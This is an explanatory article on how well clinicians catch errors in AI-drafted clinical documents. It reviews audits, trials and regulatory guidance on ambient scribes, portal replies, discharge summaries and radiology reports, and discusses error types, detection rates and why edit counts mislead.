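# Why clinicians who sign off AI drafts miss plausible errors, and which review designs catch more

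## What a clinician's signature on an AI draft is meant to guarantee

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write first drafts of many documents that doctors and nurses used to write themselves. A clinician reads the draft, edits it where needed and approves it. After this approval, called the sign-off, the text goes to the patient or enters the medical record. Everyone involved accepts that the drafts contain errors, and the clinician's reading is the safeguard against them. How well it works depends on how many errors the drafts contain and how many of them a busy reader catches.

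AI models draft several kinds of clinical text, including replies to messages that patients send their clinic through an online portal. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes 35 studies of such replies. Most of the live pilots ran in the message inbox of Epic, an electronic records system. Clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Software known as "ambient scribes" records a consultation, transcribes it and condenses the transcript into a visit note. Other tools draft discharge summaries and letters from the patient's record, or draft radiology reports for a radiologist to check against the images.

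In each case the reviewer sees finished prose that can be edited, but the source available to check it against varies. A radiologist still has the images, whereas a visit note comes from a conversation that has ended, and the reviewer may have only memory to check it against. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to ask suppliers whether users can view the transcript. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary as accurate, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. After that, the clinician's and patient's memories may be the only evidence of an error the reviewer missed.

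### Who relies on the signature

Under the same NHS guidance, the user is "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what enters the record, and staff are expected to check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful. The guidance includes a suggested closing line for letters, stating that a professional has reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it. The patient and the next doctor who opens the file therefore have reason to assume that a signed document has been checked.

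Regulators also rely on the clinician's check. On 29 July 2026 Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) ruled on which scribes count as medical devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), software that only summarises a consultation, or only drafts a discharge summary or letter, is not a medical device and is not regulated as one. The stated reason is that clerical help is neither diagnosis nor treatment. But a clinician reviews the output in all five of the MHRA's examples of exempt products, and one of the contrasting examples is an agent that saves its notes and orders tests without review. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of commercial scribes, concludes that the ruling rests on the clinician's review, which goes slightly further than the MHRA's text.

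An NHS England director and the MHRA's chief executive wrote to NHS managers the same day. Their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), asks boards to make sure that users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" the output before anyone relies on it for care. It lists automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output when other available information contradicts it, among the risks to consider, but sets no standard for how well the review has to work. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates objected that the ruling leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* points out that suppliers previously needed a basic device registration to join the NHS's list of scribes.

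The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on the companies that build the systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text as of 27 July 2026, requires these companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also supply the systems in a way that lets overseers understand the limitations, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. The duty has not started yet, and the AI Act Documents edition of *Article 14* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 for different groups of high-risk systems. An AI scribe that does only clerical work may fall outside the high-risk category.

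According to press reports collected in *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026), Ontario's Auditor General examined tests of 20 AI scribes approved for doctors' use. In the tests, which used simulated consultations, nine scribes fabricated information and twelve recorded the wrong drug. Officials responded that doctors must review the notes.

### Error types and measures

Draft errors fall into two broad types. A commission error is invented or wrong content. In one chest-pain consultation from Fox and colleagues' audit, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. As a result, a later doctor might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. An omission error is important content that the draft leaves out. In another consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note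 included a prescription and no allergy status.

Both notes contain plausible errors, meaning that the draft is fluent and clinically believable, and a reviewer can detect the error only from the source or outside knowledge. The omission is harder to handle. As *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) notes, a reviewer can delete a false statement on sight but has to notice a gap and then rebuild the missing part of the visit from memory.

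The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer corrects or flags. What remains is the residual error rate:

residual errors per draft = errors per draft before review × (1 − detection rate)

If 100 drafts contain 10 errors in total and a reviewer detects one third of them, the reviewer fixes about 3 and signs off on about 7. That detection rate is realistic, since physicians in direct tests miss most planted errors. Raising it to two thirds would leave about 3 errors. Halving the errors in the drafts would do the same, provided the reviewer still caught one third of them when errors became rarer.

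A false alarm is a flag or correction made where the draft was right. Any account of detection should also report false alarms, because a reviewer who rewrote every line would catch every error. False alarms take time and sometimes do harm. A clinician who "corrects" a dose that was right has added an error that the formula above does not count.

It also matters whether a study counts errors or documents. Suppose a reviewer catches each error with probability one third, independently of the others. The same reviewer then produces very different figures, depending on how many errors each flawed draft contains and what the study counts as a success:

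| Errors in the draft | Share of errors caught | Drafts where the reviewer catches at least one | Drafts where the reviewer catches all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 56% | 11% |
| 4 | 33% | 80% | 1% |

Reviewers can therefore have "caught the problem" in 80% of flawed drafts and still have missed two thirds of the errors. In practice, catching one error is probably not independent of catching another in the same draft, so the table shows only how much the two measures can differ.

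### How many errors the drafts contain

Fox and colleagues released the most detailed recent count of errors in August 2026. They put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes: 57 recordings of British primary-care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American outpatient encounters, and 40 consultations they wrote themselves. One product wrote two notes per consultation, which brought the total to 565 notes. An AI model searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed its own filter for importance. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these against the transcript, and a third settled disagreements. After this check, 618 remained.

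At least one of those verified failures appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). The share ranged from 21.3% for one product to 42.3% for another, but the products received the consultations by different routes, and the authors decline to rank them. None of the products had access to a patient record, which in a real clinic would often supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate is 24.8%.

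The largest group, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One note recorded half the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified. Another 93 findings were invented names or sexes, and 53 were working diagnoses that one product left out although the doctor had stated them aloud. A further 42 came from ten consultations with no physical examination, where the notes presented the patient's history as the clinician's own observations.

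Two searches could find the same error, so 618 overstates the number of distinct mistakes. The main grouping gives about 265, or 0.47 per note and 1.5 per flawed note, while a cruder grouping gives between 352 and 529. If clinicians caught one third of the 0.47 errors per note, the formula gives about 0.31 remaining, or nearly one for every three signed notes. This is only an illustration, since no clinician reviewed these notes for sign-off.

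The clinicians' checks leave some doubt about the count. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12, but both also accepted as genuine all 13 of the rejected candidates mixed in among them. The models may have applied a stricter standard than a doctor would, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever they are asked to confirm. The samples are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The authors also build evaluation tools for a living, though they used none of their commercial products in the measurement.

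### Why published rates disagree

Fox and colleagues tested how much their own standard affected the results. They had one of the models rejudge 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes under a less strict instruction, which was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note enters the record. The share of candidates it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

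This also affects the detection rate, which is the share of listed errors that a clinician corrects. On that sample, the full panel upheld 134 candidate errors, and the lenient reading upheld those plus 889 more. A clinician who corrected only the 134 would score 100% against the strict list and 13% against the lenient one. The lenient list is arguably closer to what clinicians are expected to check at sign-off, though the errors on the strict list are harder to dispute.

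Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors annotate nearly 13,000 sentences of model-written notes. The doctors found invented content in 1.47% of these sentences, and found that the notes had omitted something from 3.45% of transcript sentences. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors fall at random, 1.47% per sentence means that about 36% of notes contain at least one sentence with invented content, which is close to "one note in three".

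Measured error rates also depend on who reviews the drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had the advantage of studying real patients. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 drafts from their own clinics. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations (content made up by the AI) in 11.5%, and errors that could do serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. The physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so these figures are better read as minimums. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians, whose review most resembles sign-off, found errors in only 6.2% of the same notes.

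The audits diverge most on omissions, which make up 23.1% of all errors in the audit by Fox and colleagues and 54% to 86% in the earlier audits they compare. Different counting rules probably explain much of the gap. Their panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, partly because it did not count a fact as omitted if it appeared elsewhere in the note. As a share of notes, their omission figure is 15.4%, close to the 18% at Davis.

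None of these rates shows that AI drafts are worse than what clinicians write unaided. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. But a doctor has to recall the visit to write a note, and can approve a draft without recalling much. At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data exactly as the scribe had written them, though some of those notes no doubt needed no changes.

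Older figures from an earlier generation of models still circulate. Kornblith and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 summarise 100 emergency department visits. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5's were free of errors. Of the GPT-4 summaries, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out relevant information, though most of the errors had little potential for harm. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but we can't conclude this by comparing that 33% with the 69% of notes that had no verified failure in the 2026 census, because the two studies used different source material and different standards of error.

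## How often clinicians catch errors in AI drafts

To measure a reviewer's detection rate, researchers need to know which errors were in the draft before review. They can plant errors, or they can save the original draft, check it against the patient's record and see which errors remain in the signed version. Both methods take a lot of work, and few teams have used either. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Most measured how often clinicians used the drafts, how long they spent, how much text they changed or how raters judged the replies. Only a handful of small studies directly address detection. In an older study of dictated notes, review appeared much more effective, but clinicians were not the only reviewers.

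### Portal replies with known errors

The cleanest test is Biro and colleagues' *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One draft got a medication's name wrong through a typing error, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they were signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood.

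In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 physicians reviewed four AI drafts that contained errors. At least 13 of them missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. The average physician missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Only one addressed the errors in all four, so the other 19 each sent at least one erroneous reply.

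The one physician who caught all four errors may not have been unusually careful. If each of the 20 physicians had a one-third chance of catching each error, independently of the others, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of them caught all four. The small sample also makes it hard to compare detection rates between errors. Five of 20 is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 47%, and seven of 20 is 35%, with an interval from about 18% to 57%. Fox and colleagues, who found that AI checkers notice wrong statements far more readily than omissions, point out that Biro's physicians caught both kinds of error at about the same rate. They call the comparison only indicative, and four errors are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

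Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35–45%) sent each erroneous draft without edits, and 13 to 15 missed each error. Between four and eight physicians per draft must therefore have changed the text but left the error in, so failure to open or read the draft can't explain all the misses.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% thought the drafts safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. Some of this trust was misplaced, given what they had just sent. But 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of these errors, and a physician who had noticed one bad draft in 18 would have had decent grounds for trusting the rest. Reviewers can only base their trust on the errors they notice, so those who miss most of them will think the drafts better than they are, and may then check less.

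Biro and colleagues also think that the reliability of most of the drafts may have made the physicians less watchful. They mention automation bias, workload and the tendency to accept a plausible answer as well, and their experiment can't separate these explanations. It also didn't have any physicians answer the same messages without drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. Physicians in a real clinic might catch more errors because they know the child, or fewer because they still have 60 messages to answer at the end of the day.

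### A trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomised trial from October 2026, which has the advantage of real patients. The trial randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from templates as usual. For the other, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) running on the premises wrote a draft for clinicians to review. The analysis covered 117 cases, 59 conventional and 58 with AI drafts. The main question was whether families would understand the information better with AI drafts, and they did not (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10).

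The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). The counts are small, and some errors may have come from the same document or reviewer, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation can look normal. "MS" may stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and each makes sense in some patient's notes. An unsupported addition may look just as normal to an outsider, but the clinician who has just treated the child has a good chance of knowing that it didn't happen.

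Clinicians caught 24 of the 44 errors of both types, or 55%, which reduced them from 0.76 per draft to 0.34 per signed document. This combined rate depends heavily on the mix of errors. Suppose a better model made only four unsupported additions instead of 22 but misread abbreviations as often as before, and clinicians remained equally good at catching each type. The total would fall from 44 errors to 26, but the detection rate would also fall, from 55% to about 36%. The detection rate can therefore drop without reviewers becoming less careful, and a combined rate measured with one drafting tool will not carry over to another.

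The trial's most reassuring finding is that none of the 117 final physician-facing records had a discrepancy that the assessors rated seriously consequential. The finding carries some weight because the patients and clinical work were real. But only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, and finding no such discrepancies in 58 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. It is also hard to know whether the reviewers caught any serious errors, because the drafts may have contained none. The trial took place in a single department, about a quarter of the randomised children are missing from the analysis, and the researchers did not measure long-term health outcomes.

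### Discharge notes from a hospital in Seoul

Reviewers did better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), although almost everything about the set-up helped them. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, they took the same cases in a new order and edited drafts from a model the hospital had developed. An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

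Each physician had written their own note on this patient earlier in the session, so they knew the case much better than someone signing a stack of drafts after a shift. The set contained only one invented item, which is too few to establish a detection rate or determine whether experience matters.

The audit also found six omissions. To judge their importance, Song and colleagues looked at what the physicians had written by hand, and in 21 of 36 instances the physician had left out the same item. They conclude that the missing details were probably minor, which seems fair. In the other 15 instances, however, a physician working alone had recorded the item. They checked the edited drafts only for the invention and not for the omissions. It would have been informative to see how often the same physician added the missing item when editing the draft.

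Three other emergency physicians then rated all the notes on a five-point scale without knowing which were which. For correctness, the untouched drafts averaged 4.45, the edited drafts 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. Completeness followed the same order. Editing clearly improved only conciseness, and some edits may have replaced correct text with errors. The evidence that editing did harm is weak, because the differences are small and the raters did not agree closely on correctness. When the researchers used only each rater's first look at a case, the gap in correctness between untouched and edited drafts was no longer significant.

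The handwritten notes scored lowest on correctness and took a median of 69.5 seconds each, compared with 32 for an edited draft. A physician can miss errors in a draft and still sign a better note than they would have written alone. In that case it may make sense to use the drafts, but the signature is still weak evidence that anyone has found the errors in them.

### Final versions that stay close to the draft

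Some studies compared what clinicians write with and without a draft, rather than counting missed errors. In a simulation at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, GPT-4 drafted replies to questions from 100 invented cancer patients. Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that 58% of the drafts were safe and usable as they stood, while 7.7% posed a safety risk if sent unedited. The model usually got the medical facts right, but tended to make mistakes in its overall clinical judgement and in recognising how urgent a situation was. Two of Biro's four drafts went wrong in the same way.

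Hu and colleagues found that replies six radiation oncologists wrote themselves differed significantly in content from GPT-4's drafts. The drafts had more patient education and less content about direct action. When the oncologists started from a draft, their replies resembled it. If a draft explains a symptom at length but fails to tell the patient to come in today, a reply based on it will probably have the same gap. But the study compared categories of content, so it doesn't show how many of the unsafe drafts the oncologists corrected.

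The Seoul study also found that physicians' edited notes resembled the AI drafts more than the notes they had written by hand. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the same physician's handwritten note. For one of the six physicians, the edited notes were about as close to the handwritten versions as to the drafts. Resemblance to the draft is not necessarily a fault, because a correct draft does not need rewriting.

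Interviews with eye surgeons in India suggest how clinicians come to leave questionable advice in AI drafts. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts for others, and for the rest told the model what to change. One draft told patients that they could wash their hair after a week. The surgeon reviewing it would have said two weeks but left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong" and he edited only where he strongly disagreed. He seems to have held his own writing to a stricter standard than the drafts he edited. Whether the one-week advice counts as a missed error depends on who is classifying the errors.

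The surgeons did correct some clear mistakes, including an assurance to patients that no needle goes into the eye during the operation and an instruction to fast for six hours when two would be enough. Here too, the assisted answers did better than the unassisted ones. Out of 144 answers in each group, colleagues who rated them blind judged 14 of those written from scratch to be harmful, compared with 7 of the edited drafts and 5 of those revised by instruction. The surgeons' own answers averaged only about 90 characters, compared with 335 for edited drafts, which may have lowered their ratings for both completeness and safety.

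In ordinary work, clinicians also choose which drafts to use. In live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, they used between 12% and 36%. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) started from the expectation that clinicians would reject drafts with obvious flaws but might miss subtler mistakes in reasoning. The researchers did find relatively more subtle errors, including failures to escalate care, where clinicians had used the draft. Studies that look only at edited text don't count the errors clinicians catch by discarding a draft. Discarding bad drafts also means that the drafts clinicians go on to edit have fewer obvious errors, and the errors that remain are harder to catch.

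### Dictated notes

The best evidence that people can correct a machine's draft comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American hospital groups. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of every recording, playing the audio repeatedly and at different speeds, and compared each version of the note with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect the patient's future care.

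| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech-recognition draft | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference, in a passage about clinicians editing and approving AI drafts. Transcriptionists made most of that difference, removing 427 of the 468 clinically significant errors (91%). Physicians then reduced the number from 41 to 21, a net reduction of about half. Because an AI draft usually goes straight to the clinician, the physicians' net reduction is the figure to compare with sign-off of AI drafts.

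Half is still better than the third in Biro's simulation, and the physicians had a harder job because transcriptionists had already fixed the easy errors. The physicians also seem to have concentrated on clinically significant errors, which fell by 49% at this last stage, while other errors fell by 27%. These are net figures, so any new errors the physicians introduced would offset some of their corrections. Results varied by type of document. Total errors fell from 128 to 53 in office notes, but only from 195 to 163 in discharge summaries.

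When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks around it for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The marks are easy to see, so some physicians probably signed the notes without reading them, or read them very quickly.

Dictation is probably easier to check than an AI draft. The physician composed the text and knows, at least for a while, what it should say. Speech-recognition software is also designed to reproduce every word, whereas an ambient scribe selects what to include, and the clinician has to remember the whole conversation to check that selection. Speech-recognition errors are also often obvious nonsense, which a language model rarely writes. In Zhou's sample, "serial high resolution anoscopy" became "cereal high resolution anoscopy",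 and "lamotrigine therapy" became "layman will try therapy".

Other dictation errors read perfectly well. The software turned "inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" into "adequate evaluation", which reverses the meaning. In another note, the physician had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software dropped "PRN" and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it, so the instruction in the signed note was to take an opioid every four hours. The share of errors that were clinically significant rose from 5.7% in the raw text to 8.9% after the transcriptionists edited it, as one would expect if they were best at removing harmless nonsense.

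Physicians sometimes missed errors even in notes they had dictated themselves. One signed a note that said "grown mass" instead of "groin mass". Delay may partly explain this, because physicians signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them, and may have seen many other patients by then.

Unlike most clinicians, the transcriptionists corrected text as their whole job and could work from the recording. Clinicians who check the software's output themselves have done worse. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian study of emergency department clinicians, who took 18% longer with speech recognition than with a keyboard and mouse and produced documents with 4.3 times as many errors. They also cite a study of breast imaging in which 23% of reports made with speech recognition contained major errors, against 4% of those dictated conventionally. Today's software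 is better at recognising speech, so these error rates may be out of date, but they are still evidence that results from a process with a professional editor won't carry over to one without.

Even trained annotators looking only for errors miss some. When two of them independently marked up 33 of Zhou's notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, although most of the discrepancies concerned minor words. A clinician with half a minute and no reference transcript is unlikely to do better.

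### Why edit counts do not measure detection

Hospitals and vendors can collect data on edits almost for free, because the software stores both the draft and the final version. It is tempting to use these data as a sign that review is working. If clinicians change most drafts, they must be reading them, and if they are reading them they are presumably catching errors. The studies above allow a rough check on that reasoning:

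| Drafts under review | Share of drafts that clinicians edited | Share of errors that they corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four erroneous portal replies in Biro's simulation | 55–65% | 25–35% |
| Discharge documents in the paediatric trial | 83% | 82% of unsupported additions, 27% of wrong abbreviation expansions |
| Answers about cataract surgery that surgeons edited directly | 24% | Not measured |

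An edit rate measures how often clinicians change drafts, not how many errors they catch, and most edits don't correct errors. Sharma and colleagues sorted the surgeons' edits, including those made by instructing the AI, into 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions of missing or locally relevant information, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and 9 rewordings. Fewer than one in five was a correction. When the surgeons edited drafts directly, they mostly shortened them, from an average of 356 characters to 264.

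Measuring the amount of change doesn't solve this. The usual measure is edit distance, the number of characters or words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the final text. Changing a dose from 10 mg to 1 mg takes one character, and restoring the missing "PRN" to the oxycodone prescription takes three, while deleting a friendly closing paragraph may take 200. By this measure, a clinician who trims every draft but misses every wrong dose will look far more diligent than one who corrects only the doses.

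Low edit rates are ambiguous too. The surgeons left 110 of 144 drafts unchanged, and many of these were probably fine. If a clinic's edit rate falls from 80% to 40% over a year, the model may have improved, or staff may have got used to its style or stopped reading closely. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the clinic can't tell which is right from the edit rate alone. The edit rate is still a reasonable measure of how much work the drafts save. It can also reveal the most extreme failures, because if a draft containing an error goes out unedited, the reviewer certainly missed it.

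Edit data can yield a detection rate only if someone other than the signing clinician checks a sample of drafts against the source, lists the errors, and then sees which remain after sign-off. Taylor and colleagues had a vendor's figures for how much of each note physicians had edited, but their only list of errors came from the same physicians. An independent audit costs more and is possible only while the source still exists. Where an organisation deletes the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed, as NHS England's guidance allows, the auditors have to take their sample before then.

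## Which errors show on the page and which need the source

Clinicians in the paediatric trial removed most of the statements the model had invented but corrected only about a quarter of its wrong abbreviation expansions, so the kind of error evidently matters. Errors can be sorted by what a reviewer needs to detect them. Some can be detected from the sentence alone, and others by comparing it with another part of the draft. Some require the right medical knowledge, and others require the source, which could be the chart, an image, a recording or the patient. Plausible errors are those that require either the knowledge or the source.

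The same mistake can need different evidence in different drafts:

| Error | Sentence alone | Another part of the draft | Medical knowledge | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelt drug | The result is not a word | The correct name appears elsewhere | The dose does not suit the drug named | Medication list, if the slip produces another real drug |
| Wrong side | Seldom enough | The findings mention the left hand, the conclusion the right | The organ is normally on the other side | Image or patient, if the draft has the wrong side throughout |
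| Invented normal examination | Seldom enough | The note is of a telephone call | The finding does not fit the illness | The clinician's memory, or sometimes a recording |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | The expansion makes no sense | The note spells out the right term elsewhere | The condition is very unlikely in this patient | The record that contained the abbreviation |
| Missing allergy | Never enough | The allergy heading is empty | A prescription calls for an allergy check | Chart, recording or patient |

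A misspelt drug name is usually the easiest of the five errors to find, unless the misspelling produces the name of another drug. Hydroxyzine, for example, is an antihistamine, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure. If the draft names the wrong one, every word is still spelt correctly, and a reviewer who doesn't know why the patient takes the drug has no reason to question it.

Comparing parts of a draft can expose an error in a fact only if the draft states that fact more than once. For a study of AI judges (models that check other models' notes), Fox and colleagues prepared a set of corrected clinical notes and mapped where each fact appeared. Only 32% of 1,791 facts appeared in more than one place, though the share was about half for critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong. Even a second mention may not help, because a model that transcribes a dose incorrectly may well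 repeat the error in the plan.

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong-side error that is visible in the text. The report describes a bone fragment beside the left little finger, then concludes that the right one may be fractured. A reader can see that one statement is wrong but needs the image to know which. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a program that judged suspected wrong-side errors with 97.4% accuracy from the text and 98.3% when it could also consult the image. The small gain probably understates the value of the image, because the test used reports that another program had flagged from their wording.

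An invented normal examination is even harder to spot for anyone except the clinician who saw the patient. Two of the three commercial scribes in Fox and colleagues' audit wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, an error a reader can catch if the note mentions the telephone. After a visit in person, an invented "abdomen soft, non-tender" looks the same as a true entry. A recording may not show whether the examination took place, because clinicians often examine patients without describing what they find.

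Reviewers can miss an error even when they have all the evidence they need to catch it. Most of the physicians in Biro's simulation missed both the ketoacidosis, which took medical knowledge to recognise, and the typing error in a drug name, which they could presumably have spotted from the sentence alone.

### What readers catch when told to look

Several teams have asked doctors to proofread documents with planted errors, mostly to compare them with an AI model. The highest scores come from University Hospital Cologne, where Gertz and colleagues put 150 errors into 100 of 200 radiology reports. The errors were omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes, confusions of left and right, and a mixed group. The Radiological Society of North America's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) reports that two senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors on average,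 while two attending radiologists and two residents (doctors in training) averaged 80.0%. The best senior caught 94.7%, so the other must have caught about 84%.

Hall (2024) adds in *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* that the seniors caught 91% of wrong-side errors and the residents 89%. The three groups averaged between 43 and 67 seconds per report. The detection rates are far above the one third in Biro's simulation, but the researchers suspected that the radiologists had read more carefully because they knew they were being observed.

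Human readers in Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, did much worse than those in Cologne despite taking longer. Individual readers caught between 33% and 69% of the factual errors in head CT reports from a public database, spending 82 to 121 seconds on each report. Haste is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though the reports, the planted errors and the readers all differed between the studies.

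Shen and colleagues gave 12 radiologists in China 100 emergency reports, half of which contained planted errors, 64 in all. Individual detection rates ranged from 36% for one resident to 94% for one senior. The false alarms were few, affecting between 2% and 8% of the reports, so the high scorers hadn't simply flagged everything. Adding up the 12 readers' results by type of error gives the following:

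| Type of error | Share caught, all readers | Range across readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong side | 73% | 28–100% |
| Spelling | 65% | 50–100% |
| Insertion or substitution of words | 63% | 25–100% |
| Omission of words or findings | 62% | 42–92% |
| Other, such as dates and units | 55% | 8–83% |

The ranges are wide partly because each reader saw only 8 to 18 errors of each type. (The article's abstract gives one resident's detection rate for omissions as 25%, but its detailed results list 5 of 12, or 42%, which agrees with that resident's total.) Even so, readers whose only job was to find errors missed about a third of them, though all were supposed to be detectable from the text. Access to the images would not have solved that problem. The spelling errors were probably harder to spot than their English equivalents, since mistakes in typing Chinese by sound tend to produce a real character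 with the wrong meaning.

Planted errors may differ from those that arise in ordinary work. Shen and colleagues partly tested this by having other radiologists read 100 reports from two other hospitals, half of which had failed quality control. An attending radiologist caught 72% of the 60 errors, much like the attendings in the main test, and a resident caught 62%, more than any of the four residents in the main test. But quality control had already found these errors, so the test left out any that it had missed.

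The mix of errors was also unrealistic. Wrong-side errors made up 18 of the 64 planted errors, but only 6 of the 117 confirmed errors that an AI model found in 800 real reports. Omissions were the most common type in the real reports, at 56 of the 117. Detection rates were similar enough across error types that a realistic mix would probably not have changed the overall result much.

### Errors that take medical knowledge

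MEDEC (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 3,848 clinical texts for testing error detection, is a better test of medical knowledge. Each text contains either one error or none. For one part of the collection, annotators took questions from medical board exams and wrote a wrong answer into the patient's story. For the other, medical students added errors to real notes from University of Washington hospitals, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

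In one exam-based text, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. The stated diagnosis is aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and the text later notes that he has no audible murmurs. Aortic stenosis typically causes a murmur, and the other findings point to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. A layperson would see no conflict, but both doctors who served as the human comparison caught the error. Whether such an error is plausible depends on the reader, and a specialist may immediately spot one that a colleague from another field would sign off on.

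Other cases are more debatable. In one, a woman with heartburn, fatigue and mild anaemia is tested for blood in her stool, but the official answer was to refer her for an endoscopy. One doctor marked the text as correct, and the other thought the mistake was a failure to follow up an earlier cervical biopsy. Some of the errors the benchmark counts as missed are probably disagreements about good care.

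The accuracies often cited for the two doctors, 0.81 and 0.69, cover only the exam-based texts. Across all 569 texts they read, one doctor's accuracy was 0.80 and the other's was 0.72. Accuracy counts correct decisions on both sound and faulty texts, so it is not a detection rate. About half of the test texts contain an error, so a reader who flagged every text would score about 0.51. Recall, the share of faulty texts that a doctor flagged, is closer to what matters at sign-off. For wrong diagnoses, recall was 83% and 72%.

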